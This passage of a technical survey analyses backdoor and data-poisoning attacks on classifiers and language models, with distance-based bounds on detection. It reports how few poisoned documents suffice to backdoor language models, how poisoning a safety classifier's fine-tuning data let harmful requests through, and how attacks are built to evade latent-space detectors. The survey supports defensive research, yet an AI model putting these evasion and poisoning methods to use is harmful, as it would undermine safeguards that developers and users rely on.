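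If the clean data never use some direction and the attacker knows it, the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. Peinemann and colleagues show that the learner effectively fits two separate models, one to the clean data and one to the poisoned example. On clean inputs, the poisoned model predicts exactly what a model trained without the poison would. The two budget curves are consistent with this, because m is infinite in an unused direction, so any positive ρ is enough.

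The theorem extends to ReLU networks, a standard type of neural network, under stronger conditions. The layers must be very wide, the weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poisoned example.

In experiments on seven datasets, Peinemann and colleagues found that one poisoned example was enough to make classifiers assign the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Performance on clean data fell slightly in some cases. The required lengths were far below the theoretical bound, and on CIFAR-10 the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image. However, the test trigger was about four times that length. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the trigger's length exceeds the distance between a black image and a white one, so adding it to any image would push some pixels out of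 range. The study doesn't consider stealth, only whether the attack is possible.

### Counting poisoned documents in language models

Language models learn from so much text that even a small poison rate would mean a very large number of poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents.

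Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each combination three times. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by the rise in perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

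The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. Excluding the runs with half or double the usual training data, the largest model trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. If the attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the text, the failure of 100 documents on the smallest model would imply that the largest needs more than 2,000, but it needed at most 250. The number of documents needed could still grow somewhat with model size, since the experiment shows only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250.

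In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate directly. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point. This backdoor switched the model's output from English to German. With poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Concentrating those examples in fewer updates made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

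The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a formula fitted to these results, the required number grows with the dataset size n like ln(ln n), which adds only a handful of examples over that range. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more. With 1,000 training examples, reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

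These counts describe what it takes to create a backdoor, not whether it lasts. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor, and fine-tuning that taught the model to answer German questions in English nearly removed it. About 100 examples of that kind cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the safety training given to commercial models.

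In the Anthropic study *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models that screen requests to an AI system for harmful content. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model, to flag requests related to biological harm. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned examples to training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples, and repeated each combination three times. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time at all three sizes, although ρ fell from about 0.4% in the smallest set to about 0.1% in the largest.

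On a classifier trained with Anthropic's internal data, the same attack let 67 of 100 harmful test requests through with 32 poisoned examples, and all 100 through with 128. The number of poisoned examples needed can therefore differ between set-ups, even if it hardly changes with the size of the dataset. Each of these two results comes from a single training run.

### Why the distance to the poisoned mixture can vanish

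In the largest model of Souly and colleagues, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion. Measured in tokens, the poison rate is

ρ = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶,

or 0.00016%. By the mixture formulas, the TV between the clean data P and the poisoned mixture M is then at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the Hellinger distance is at most about 0.0009. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the corpus grows, both distances tend to zero. Within the range tested, the attack kept working.

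The budget curves do not fully explain the finding of Souly and colleagues, although Seddik and Seddik present their result as its theoretical counterpart. Under their formula, a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed poisoned share ρ, so the number of poisoned examples must grow with the dataset. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, ρ fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the trigger phrase stayed the same. According to the curves, the trigger would have needed to be 2.2 times as strong with feature learning, or 4.7 times as strong without it.

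The unused direction in Peinemann and colleagues' theorem is probably a better comparison. If ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, adding more ordinary text lowers the share of poisoned data but gives the model few examples that contradict the backdoor.

The distance between P and M describes a single random draw, whereas training uses the whole dataset. If k of the n documents are poisoned, ρ is k/n. If clean documents also never contain the trigger, H²(P,M) is about k/(2n), so n·H², which measures the evidence in the whole dataset, stays near k/2. For 250 poisoned documents, that is about 125 regardless of corpus size. As the corpus grows, each document becomes less informative on average, but training still includes all 250 poisoned ones.

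## Distances between representations inside the network

A trained model can help a defender find the poisoned examples in its training set. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to search thousands of pixel directions for it. But a backdoored network responds to the trigger, so many detectors instead compare the network's latent representations of the examples, usually those from the last hidden layer.

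*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) describes how defenders usually look for poisoned examples. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the representations of all examples with a given label, and checks whether they split into two groups. Clean classes normally form one group, but in the target class the poisoned examples tend to form a second, which the defender deletes before retraining. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the split. The network may learn a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image, or it may learn the trigger as a separate rule that uses none of the target class's ordinary features.

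### What a layer does to a distance

Let f be the function that turns an input into its representation, and let f(P) and f(Q) be the distributions of clean and triggered representations. As noted earlier, applying the same function to both distributions never raises TV, because every event about the representation is also an event about the input. So

TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P,Q).

Hellinger distance behaves the same way. If f gives several inputs the same representation, their contribution to the overlap changes from the sum of √(pq) to the square root of (sum of p)·(sum of q). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is at least as large, so merging inputs never lowers the overlap and therefore never raises H. Both results are cases of the data-processing inequality. Since each layer uses only the output of the previous one, neither distance can increase from layer to layer.

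Wasserstein distance can rise. If f is L-Lipschitz, applying it to both ends of any transport plan stretches each journey by a factor of at most L, and therefore

W_p(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ L·W_p(P,Q).

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a distance could turn a trigger of length 0.01 into a shift of about 10. A network can therefore make an existing separation much easier to find, but it can't create one that the inputs lack.

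Rescaling activations, like rescaling pixel values, changes W but not TV or H. Dividing every activation in the last hidden layer by 100 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 100 makes the latent Wasserstein distance 100 times smaller without changing any predictions.

### How well triggered inputs can hide

The earlier lower bound on the TV between inputs, based on the model's own predictions, also holds at any hidden layer, because the representation there determines the label. Let s be the attack success rate and c the share of clean inputs that already receive the target label. Then, at every layer,

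s − c ≤ TV(f(P), f(Q)).

The result depends on which clean inputs the defender uses for comparison. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the attack succeeds 99% of the time, and the model gives the target label to 95% of clean target-class images and 1% of the others.

| Clean images used for comparison | Share given the target label | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 10% | 0.89 |
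| The nine other classes | 1% | 0.98 |
| The target class only | 95% | 0.04 |

The first two rows hold for every training method. For the first, the inequality TV ≤ H√(2−H²) also implies H ≥ 0.74. The latent Wasserstein distance W can still be small. If clean representations lie 0.01 to one side of the decision boundary and triggered ones 0.01 to the other, W can be as small as 0.02 while TV is 1.

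The third row still allows an attacker to evade detection, because triggered images may have almost the same representations as clean images of the target class. Poisoned training examples usually carry the target label, so detectors compare them with those same clean images.

Pooling data from all classes can also hide an attack that has no single target. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger makes the network assign each image to the next class, so it classifies a triggered image of class 3 as class 4. The pooled triggered images can then have the same distribution of representations as the pooled clean images, with a TV of 0. To see the separation, the defender has to compare the clean and triggered images within each original class.

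### The Wasserstein Backdoor

In 2021, Doan and colleagues designed a backdoor attack to keep the representations of clean and triggered images close together. The attacker controls training as well as the data, so this is not a pure data-poisoning attack. A trigger network, which computes a faint change for each image, trains in alternation with the classifier. It is trained to make the classifier give the target label and to keep the 2-Wasserstein distance (W₂) between clean and triggered representations small. They chose W₂ over measures of overlap because the two sets of representations may not overlap at all, and their densities are unknown.

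To estimate W₂ they use a sliced distance, with directions taken from the classifier instead of random ones. Let w_k be the final layer's weights for class k, scaled to length 1. With K classes, the estimate is

D = ((1/K)·Σ_k W₂(w_k·f(P), w_k·f(Q))²)^(1/2).

For CIFAR-10, this takes ten directions in a 512-dimensional space, while the random version typically needs 1,000 or more. In tests, D varied much less from sample to sample than the random version, and on handwritten digits it was also larger.

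D is not a valid distance between distributions when there are fewer classes than dimensions, although Doan and colleagues state that it is. If the trigger shifted every representation at right angles to all ten weight vectors, D would be 0, however far apart the two distributions were. Such a shift would not change any class score, but a detector could still find it. Along the ten directions that D does measure, keeping D small conflicts with making the attack succeed, since the attack works by changing the class scores.

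The attack succeeded 99% of the time on all four image datasets tested, and clean accuracy was about the same as for two other attacks with hard-to-see triggers. The all-to-all version succeeded 94% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 58% on TinyImageNet, where clean accuracy was also only 58%.

To measure latent stealth, Doan and colleagues split the representations into two clusters and compared the clusters with the true division into clean and triggered images. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Adversarial Embedding is an earlier attack that also trains the network to hide triggered representations.

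| Network and dataset | Rand index, BadNets | Rand index, Adversarial Embedding | Rand index, Wasserstein Backdoor | Success, Adversarial Embedding | Success, Wasserstein Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 0.038 | 76.4% | 99.8% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.271 | 0.014 | 91.4% | 99.7% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.997 | 0.642 | 0.101 | 74.3% | 99.9% |

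Removing the Wasserstein term made the triggered images form a clearly separate cluster again, so the term works as intended. But with a success rate of 99.8% on CIFAR-10, the TV between triggered and pooled clean representations must be about 0.9, so the attack can hide triggered images only among clean images of the target class. A low Rand index also shows only that one clustering method failed. In the earlier comparison by Tang and colleagues, the best detector still did far better than chance against this attack.

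### Can poisoned data alone hide the split?

An attacker who only supplies data cannot add a Wasserstein term to the victim's training. Qi and colleagues asked whether such an attacker must leave clean and poisoned representations separated, and designed two attacks to prevent this, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. Some of the triggered training images keep their correct labels, so the network cannot fit the data by relying on the trigger alone, but this also lowers the attack's success rate. The trigger is also weaker and more varied in training than at test time, which spreads out the poisoned representations and restores some of the lost success.

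The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled examples, or 150 poisoned examples for the clean-label attack. The silhouette score is close to 1 when two groups are well separated and close to 0 when they mix. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four detectors in the study, uses robust statistics to find outlying representations.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Success before defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Success after retraining |
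|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.47 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 93.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |

Against the blended attack, Activation Clustering, which splits each class into two clusters, removed none of the poisoned samples, while SPECTRE removed nearly all of them. A Rand index near 0 is therefore weak evidence that clean and triggered representations are indistinguishable.

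Making Adap-Blend harder to detect also made it less successful. With no correctly labelled triggered images, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time and SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poison. With 200 such images, SPECTRE found none of the poison, but the success rate fell to 74.1%. With 450, it fell to 56.5%. Using the same trigger in training and at test time reduced the success rate to 52.1%, which is unsurprising when half of the triggered training images carry their true labels.

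More poison makes both attacks easier to detect, and with 1,000 mislabelled examples they lose much of their stealth. Using less poison is not enough to hide an ordinary attack, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison from a blended attack that used only 50 poisoned examples.

Qi and colleagues showed that a data-only attack can defeat four detectors that depend on the split between clean and poisoned representations. But they still found a difference between the two groups when they used the true labels to find the best straight boundary between them. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could eliminate this difference.

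The results also transfer unevenly across datasets and architectures. Tajalli and colleagues found that Adap-Patch, at a poison rate of 0.3%, succeeded less than 1% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, while Adap-Blend reached 81.6% and 54.4%. They measured latent traces with the silhouette score and the distance D of Doan and colleagues, and the two often ranked attacks differently. Combined rankings of eight attacks agreed fairly well between two convolutional networks (rank correlation 0.73) but poorly between one of these and a vision transformer (0.35), on which some attacks largely failed.

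### Matching average representations

Another way to compare representations is to compare their averages. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is

MMD(P,Q) = ‖E_P f(x) − E_Q f(x)‖,

where f maps inputs into a feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. For some choices of f, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. For an ordinary network layer it can be zero for very different distributions with the same mean. Mixing scales it exactly, so MMD(P,M) = ρ·MMD(P,Q).

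MMD is central to dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images per class whose average features match the original's. In *SNEAKDOOR*, Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who performs the condensation and passes on a poisoned synthetic set. The attacker picks the two classes that a model confuses most often, adds small, image-specific triggers to images from one of them (the source class), and condenses those images into the other class.

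They give a bound on how far the poison moves the synthetic data for the target class. Let a be the triggered share of that class's data before condensation, e the most that a trigger changes any pixel value, and L the Lipschitz constant of f. Let δ be the greatest distance from any source-class representation to its nearest target-class representation. Condensation minimises MMD plus λ times a penalty whose curvature is at least μ. The stated bound is

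MMD(clean synthetic set, poisoned synthetic set) ≤ L²·a·(Le + δ)/(λμ).

The theorem assumes that f is Lipschitz, that each class's representations lie on a smooth surface, and that the source class lies within δ of the target class. The first steps of the proof are sound. A trigger moves a representation by at most Le, so every triggered representation lies within Le + δ of some point on the target class's surface.

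The next step is wrong because it treats this nearest-point distance as an upper bound on the distance between averages. Suppose the target class is spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the source class is spread evenly from 0.9 to 1, and the trigger changes nothing. Then Le + δ is 0, but the averages are 0.5 and 0.95. Replacing δ with Δ, the distance between the two classes' average representations, fixes this step and gives a bound of a·(Le + Δ) on the MMD between the clean and poisoned data before condensation. The bound on the synthetic sets would still need a new proof, because a later step compares gradients at two different synthetic sets as if they were the same set.

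The attack succeeded 97.3% to 100% of the time across five datasets and four condensation methods when the victim's network was of the same type as the one used for condensation. Yang and colleagues measured stealth with image similarity and recognisability scores, which do not test the MMD bound. They acknowledge that the attack needs a relatively high share of poisoned data.

### Correcting the shift

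If a trigger works by shifting representations, undoing the shift should restore the right answer. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, prove this for a simple case with two Gaussian classes and a network with one hidden layer. They move the triggered activations gradually back towards those of clean images from the same source class. The share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly rises steadily, provided that:

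- the model is wrong less than half the time on each class;
- the attack succeeds more than half the time;
- triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones.

Their defence for real networks does not change the trained weights. The defender uses a small set of clean images to reconstruct the trigger and identify the target class, then adjusts the centre, scale and limits of each neuron's activations to minimise the TV between its histograms for clean and triggered images. At test time, the corrected network reclassifies only the inputs that the original network assigns to the target class. If the two networks assign different classes, the defender treats the input as triggered and uses the corrected network's class.

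The results on CIFAR-10 include a test against the Wasserstein Backdoor.

| Attack | Success before and after | Triggered images classified correctly after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.7%, 1.4% | 88.4% | 91.2%, 90.3% |
| Warping | 91.5%, 0.4% | 85.3% | 90.3%, 89.5% |
| Blended | 97.3%, 12.8% | 62.5% | 92.6%, 89.4% |
| SIG (faint waves) | 99.9%, 1.6% | 33.6% | 92.7%, 87.2% |
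| Wasserstein Backdoor | 99.8%, 0.7% | 85.0% | 91.6%, 89.1% |

An attack designed for a small latent distance was thus about as easy to correct as a patch. The limit derived above helps explain why. The defence compares triggered images with clean images from their own source classes, and a successful attack always leaves a TV close to 1 between the two. The SIG row shows that stopping an attack is easier than recovering the true label, perhaps because adjusting neurons one at a time cannot undo changes in how they vary together.

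Li and colleagues report that the average "total variation" per neuron for the Wasserstein Backdoor fell from 8,067 to 2,789. These figures are not on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so only the relative fall of about two thirds is interpretable. The defence also depends on a usable reconstruction of the trigger. Doan and colleagues reported that their attack evades Neural Cleanse, a standard detector that reconstructs triggers, so the correction result suggests the evasion was incomplete.

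### Newer defences based on latent shifts

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) correct individual inputs while the model is running. They average the difference between triggered and clean representations at a given layer, then subtract that average from the representation of a suspect input. When they knew the trigger and used the best layer, accuracy on triggered images came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in ten of 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The largest gap was 13.4 points.

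The accuracy achieved by correction depends heavily on the layer where it is applied. For a warping attack on CIFAR-10, correction at five successive depths gave accuracies of 13%, 7%, 90%, 87% and 60%. Ahlers and colleagues explain that the early layers do not yet represent the warp as a consistent shift, while the late ones have already discarded much of the image's real content. Later correction cannot recover that lost information, because of the data-processing inequality.

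They don't know the trigger, so they estimate the shift from inputs that another detector has flagged. After ten triggered images, accuracy on triggered images was between 42% and 89%. In all 21 cases, this was higher than with ZIP, which cleans the input image itself. None of the seven attacks they tested was designed to minimise latent distance, so these results don't show whether the defence would work against the Wasserstein Backdoor.

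A small latent shift could reveal an attack. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) compute, for each class, the shortest single vector that would move every clean representation into that class. If one class's vector is unusually short, that class is the likely target. They then fine-tune the model to keep its original answers when that vector is added to its representations, and report that this removes backdoors on three image datasets while keeping accuracy on clean data high.

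By the earlier result for constant triggers, the length of that vector equals the Wasserstein distance between the clean and shifted representations. If a trigger shifts all representations by nearly the same amount, an attacker who reduces this distance makes the target class stand out more. The Wasserstein Backdoor might avoid this because it computes a separate change for each image, so no single short vector has to work for all of them.

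## What a small distance implies for detection

Latent-space detectors fail against some attacks that a better detector might still catch. The distances between the clean and triggered distributions, however, limit how well any detector can perform.

### Two kinds of mistake

A detector can raise a false alarm on clean data, with probability a, or miss poisoned data, with probability b. If A is the event that it raises the alarm, then a = P(A) and b = 1 − Q(A), so

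a + b = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A)) ≥ 1 − TV(P,Q).

Random guessing gives a + b = 1. The inequality is equivalent to the earlier limit on accuracy, (1 + TV)/2, and the same best rule achieves both.

For a training set of n independent examples, the distributions to compare are those of whole datasets, Pⁿ and Mⁿ. Hellinger distance makes this easy, because 1 − H² multiplies over independent parts:

H²(Pⁿ,Mⁿ) = 1 − (1 − H²(P,M))ⁿ ≤ n·H²(P,M).

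Combining this with TV ≤ √2·H gives

TV(Pⁿ,Mⁿ) ≤ √(2n)·H(P,M).

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler bound, nρ·TV(P,Q). For the Gaussian trigger along the wide axis, with TV(P,Q) = 0.23 and ρ = 1%, that bound exceeds 1 after about 430 examples and becomes uninformative. The Hellinger bound remains useful for much larger samples.

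### How many examples an inspector needs

Suppose first that clean inputs never carry the trigger and the inspector knows P well enough to recognise an input that P cannot produce. A single such input proves that the set contains poison, so there are no false alarms. At ρ = 1%, the inspector misses the attack only if all n examples are clean, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at n = 299.

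For the wide-axis trigger, H²(P,M) is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 examples,

TV(Pⁿ,Mⁿ) ≤ √(2000 × 4.9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.1.

The two error rates of any test then sum to at least 0.9. If clean and poisoned sets are equally common, no test is right more than 55% of the time, even if the inspector knows P, Q and ρ exactly.

The next table gives the number of examples needed to bring the sum of the error rates down to 5%. The last column uses a normal approximation to the likelihood ratio.

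| Poison rate ρ | Trigger never occurs in clean data | Wide-axis Gaussian trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 390,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 39 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3.9 billion |

If the clean and triggered distributions don't overlap, an inspector needs about 3/ρ examples, where ρ is the poison rate. If they overlap strongly, the inspector needs about 15/(ρ²χ²(Q‖P)). A tenfold cut in the poison rate then requires a hundred times as many examples, because the excess of triggered inputs has to stand out from random variation in the counts, which grows like √n. An attacker who poisons 500 of 50,000 examples with the wide-axis trigger limits the best possible test to 76% accuracy.

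The same inequality limits the attacker. A model trained on a dataset depends on the poison only through that dataset, so by the data-processing inequality, models trained on clean and poisoned sets differ in TV by at most TV(Pⁿ,Mⁿ). With 1,000 examples and the wide-axis trigger, poisoning can raise the average attack success rate by at most 10 points. More generally, if poisoning raises the average success rate by J, then

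H²(P,M) ≥ J²/(2n).

A reliable attack must therefore produce training sets that someone who knows the trigger could tell from clean ones. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, a few poisoned examples are enough to make the difference detectable, which is consistent with the single-example attacks of Peinemann and colleagues.

### A training set, an input and a model

A defender may have a training set, a single test input or a finished model to inspect, and each involves a different comparison.

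| Object of inspection | Distributions to compare | Limit on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Training set of n examples | Pⁿ and Mⁿ | TV(Pⁿ,Mⁿ) |
| Single test input | P and Q | TV(P,Q) |
| Finished model | Honest and backdoored models | TV between the two distributions of weights |

The limits can differ widely for the same attack. With the wide-axis trigger, the best test of a single input is 61% accurate, which is better than the best test of a 1,000-example training set. With 390,000 training examples, the inspector can be almost certain that the set contains poison, but still cannot judge any one example with more than 61% accuracy.

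Bounds on the training set apply to the model only if the defender runs the training. If someone else does, the model can contain a backdoor even when the data is clean. A small distance between P and M also does not make a backdoored model hard to recognise. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, detection followed the normalised distance, not the raw one.

### When the defender does not know the trigger

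So far the inspector has known either Q or which inputs are impossible under P. Pichler and colleagues study an inspector who knows P exactly but not Q. They require one detector to work for every pair of distributions with TV(P,Q) ≥ 1 − β. Because β is small, clean and triggered data barely overlap. They measure the detector's performance by the average of its two error rates, which is 1/2 for random guessing.

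If there are infinitely many possible examples and β is above 0, no detector can guarantee an error below 1/2. If there are K possible examples, then guaranteeing an error of at most α takes roughly

n ≥ √(βK·ln(1/(2α)))

training examples, when K is large.

The proof constructs an attack that defeats the detector. Let P give equal probability to all K examples. The attacker draws a list of about βK examples from P and makes the poison by picking from the list at random. The list contains at most a fraction β of the K examples, so TV(P,Q) is at least 1 − β. But each pick on its own looks exactly like a draw from P, so only repeats could reveal the list. Repeats stay unlikely until n approaches √(βK), as in the birthday problem.

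For β = 0.001 and α = 0.1, Pichler and colleagues calculate that the training set must have at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for images of CIFAR-10's size and 10¹¹⁶ for black-and-white digits. The minimum is 10⁹ for Adult, a table of census records, and about ten for Iris, a small table of flower measurements. The bound doesn't depend on how many extra clean examples the defender holds, so collecting more doesn't help.

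These numbers are for a worst case. If P is uniform over all possible images, almost every sample is random static, and photographs are far less varied. The "poison" in the proof is a list of ordinary clean examples, and training on it need not create a backdoor. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works for every distant Q, but leaves open whether one could work for every Q that makes a model misbehave.

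A worked example with two Gaussian classes partly fills this gap. The detector projects the data onto a fixed direction and tests whether the result has the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the direction flips the labels of the poisoned examples and shifts their inputs so that the projected distribution stays exactly the same. With about half of 150 examples poisoned, the classifier's boundary moved, but the test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). The attack therefore defeats one family of detectors.

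Pichler and colleagues also say that detection is always possible if clean and triggered data are disjoint. This is true for discrete data once n is large enough, as in the 299-example calculation, but false for continuous data. If triggered inputs are picked from a long enough list of points drawn from a continuous P, they look like ordinary draws, yet TV(P,Q) is exactly 1 because the list has probability zero under P. The inspector can't use the fact that triggered inputs never occur in clean data without knowing which inputs those are.

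When K is small, a simple way to detect a backdoor is to count how often each possible example occurs and compare the frequencies with P. The guarantee for this method requires n of order K²·ln(K)/ρ². For K = 100, ρ = 1% and a 10% error, that is about 380 million training examples, although fewer might be enough.

They also connect the problem to out-of-distribution detection, the task of judging from clean samples alone whether new data come from the same source. A method can learn this task for whole datasets if, with enough clean samples, its error gets arbitrarily close to the best possible, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of distributions. They prove that such a method exists exactly when a defender with enough clean samples can nearly match an inspector who knows both P and Q. In that case, the earlier sample sizes describe what a real defender could achieve. The impossibility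 theorem implies that no method can learn the task for all distant pairs, so the defender has to narrow down the possible attacks.

A version of the theorem covers single test inputs. Suppose half the cases are clean inputs to a clean model and half are triggered inputs to a backdoored one. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector is guaranteed to do better than guessing here either.

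### Triggers that are ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* reaches a similar conclusion for images. In one experiment, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". Cats in hats are unusual but possible, so an inspector cannot justify calling them poison without knowing how common they should be.

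Some triggers work even when no attacker has tampered with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph pushes an ordinary model towards the class "tennis ball", and earlier work found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10. A detector that flagged every feature that can push a model towards a class in this way would also flag features the model needs.

The paper therefore adds an assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. The strength of a feature is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. An effective trigger should be strong, since it has no effect on a model trained without poisoned examples and controls the output of one trained with enough of them. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so the researchers see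 no reason for a defence to target the attacker's trigger instead. But a defender may want to remove the attacker's data and keep examples with a strong natural feature, such as tennis balls.

The assumption makes detection possible in three steps:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data, and record each model's output on every example.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts this output from which training examples were in the subset.
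3. Search for the group of examples that most strengthen the model's outputs on one another.

If the strongest feature's lead is large enough relative to the errors of the linear formulas, the group with the largest total is exactly the set of poisoned examples. Finding that group exactly is computationally intractable in general and requires knowing how many examples are poisoned. The practical version runs an approximate search for several group sizes.

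In tests with eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the assumption initially failed for one. With 5% of the data poisoned, half the training set already contained more than enough poisoned examples, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was near zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved this.

Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The method needs a lot of compute, since each test used 100,000 models. A less compute-intensive alternative, based on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones, did slightly better against six of the attacks but left accuracy on triggered images at only 71% for one of the others.

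### Finding individual poisoned examples

Many detectors use a small clean dataset in place of full knowledge of P. In *SCR* (2026), for example, the defender doesn't know the poison rate, the type of attack, the trigger or the target class, but has a few labelled examples known to be clean. The impossibility theorem still holds when the defender only gains extra clean data, so such a detector must also assume something about how poisoned examples behave.

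Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, assume that a trigger makes a model's prediction unusually stable. Their defender inspects a training set as follows:

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data.
2. Add random noise to an example three times, and average the largest change in any class probability.
3. Calculate the same score for 100 clean examples, and set a threshold near the bottom 5% of these scores.
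4. Flag every training example that scores at or below the threshold.

Let c be the number of clean calibration examples and α the chosen percentile. If clean training examples and calibration examples are interchangeable, the score of a clean training example is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. The false-positive rate is then at most

α + 1/(c+1)

on average over calibration sets, or about 6% here. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the trigger or of the shape of P.

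On CIFAR-10 with equally common classes, the method caught between 89% and 99% of poisoned examples from ten attacks. It caught 92% of those from Adap-Patch, which Qi and colleagues designed to evade latent-space detectors. The false-positive rates ranged from 3% to 20%, and for seven of the attacks they exceeded the theoretical limit. Random variation in the choice of calibration examples has a standard deviation of only about 2.3 points, which is too small to explain the highest rates. One possible reason is that the preliminary model has trained on the examples under inspection but not on the calibration examples, so the two groups are not interchangeable.

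Lin and colleagues also state a certificate: detection is guaranteed if the trigger is at least as long as

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(p̄)).

Here σ is the size of the noise and p is the target label's probability on the triggered input. The chance that the untriggered input gets the target label under noise is at most p̄. The triggered input's score is at most ζ, which in practice is set to the detection threshold.

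The proof shows that if the score is below ζ, the trigger must be at least R long. So triggers shorter than R escape detection, but longer ones aren't guaranteed to be caught. A long trigger can also escape if the model gives the target label only very close to the exact triggered image, because a little noise then changes the prediction completely. The evidence that the method catches poison is therefore experimental.

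That evidence also requires clean calibration data similar to the training data and a preliminary model that has already learned the backdoor. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, the method caught only 42% to 83% of the poison. With triggers shorter than 0.8 and a 10% poison rate, the detection rate fell to 46.5% in that setting but stayed at 99.7% with balanced classes.

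A good detector can still be wrong about most of the examples it flags. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images carry the *BadNets* patch, and the method catches 98.5% of poisoned images and flags 5.9% of clean ones, its measured rates. It would flag about 148 poisoned images and 2,900 clean ones. Deleting them all would do little harm, but a flag is weak evidence that any particular image is poisoned.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives a guarantee that explicitly assumes a detector's scores miss at most a share α of poisoned examples on average. Among k independent poisoned examples, the chance of catching less than a share 1 − α − ε is then at most exp(−2kε²). With 500 poisoned examples, the chance that the detector falls more than 5 percentage points below 1 − α is at most about 8%. The guarantee depends entirely on how well the scores separate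 poisoned examples from clean ones, and it doesn't cover the attack's success rate after retraining.

### Models that hide a backdoor from every efficient test

A malicious trainer has options that a data poisoner lacks. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The TV between the two kinds of model can still be as high as 1, because the definition considers only efficient tests. In effect, it uses something like ℋ-divergence, with ℋ limited to those tests.

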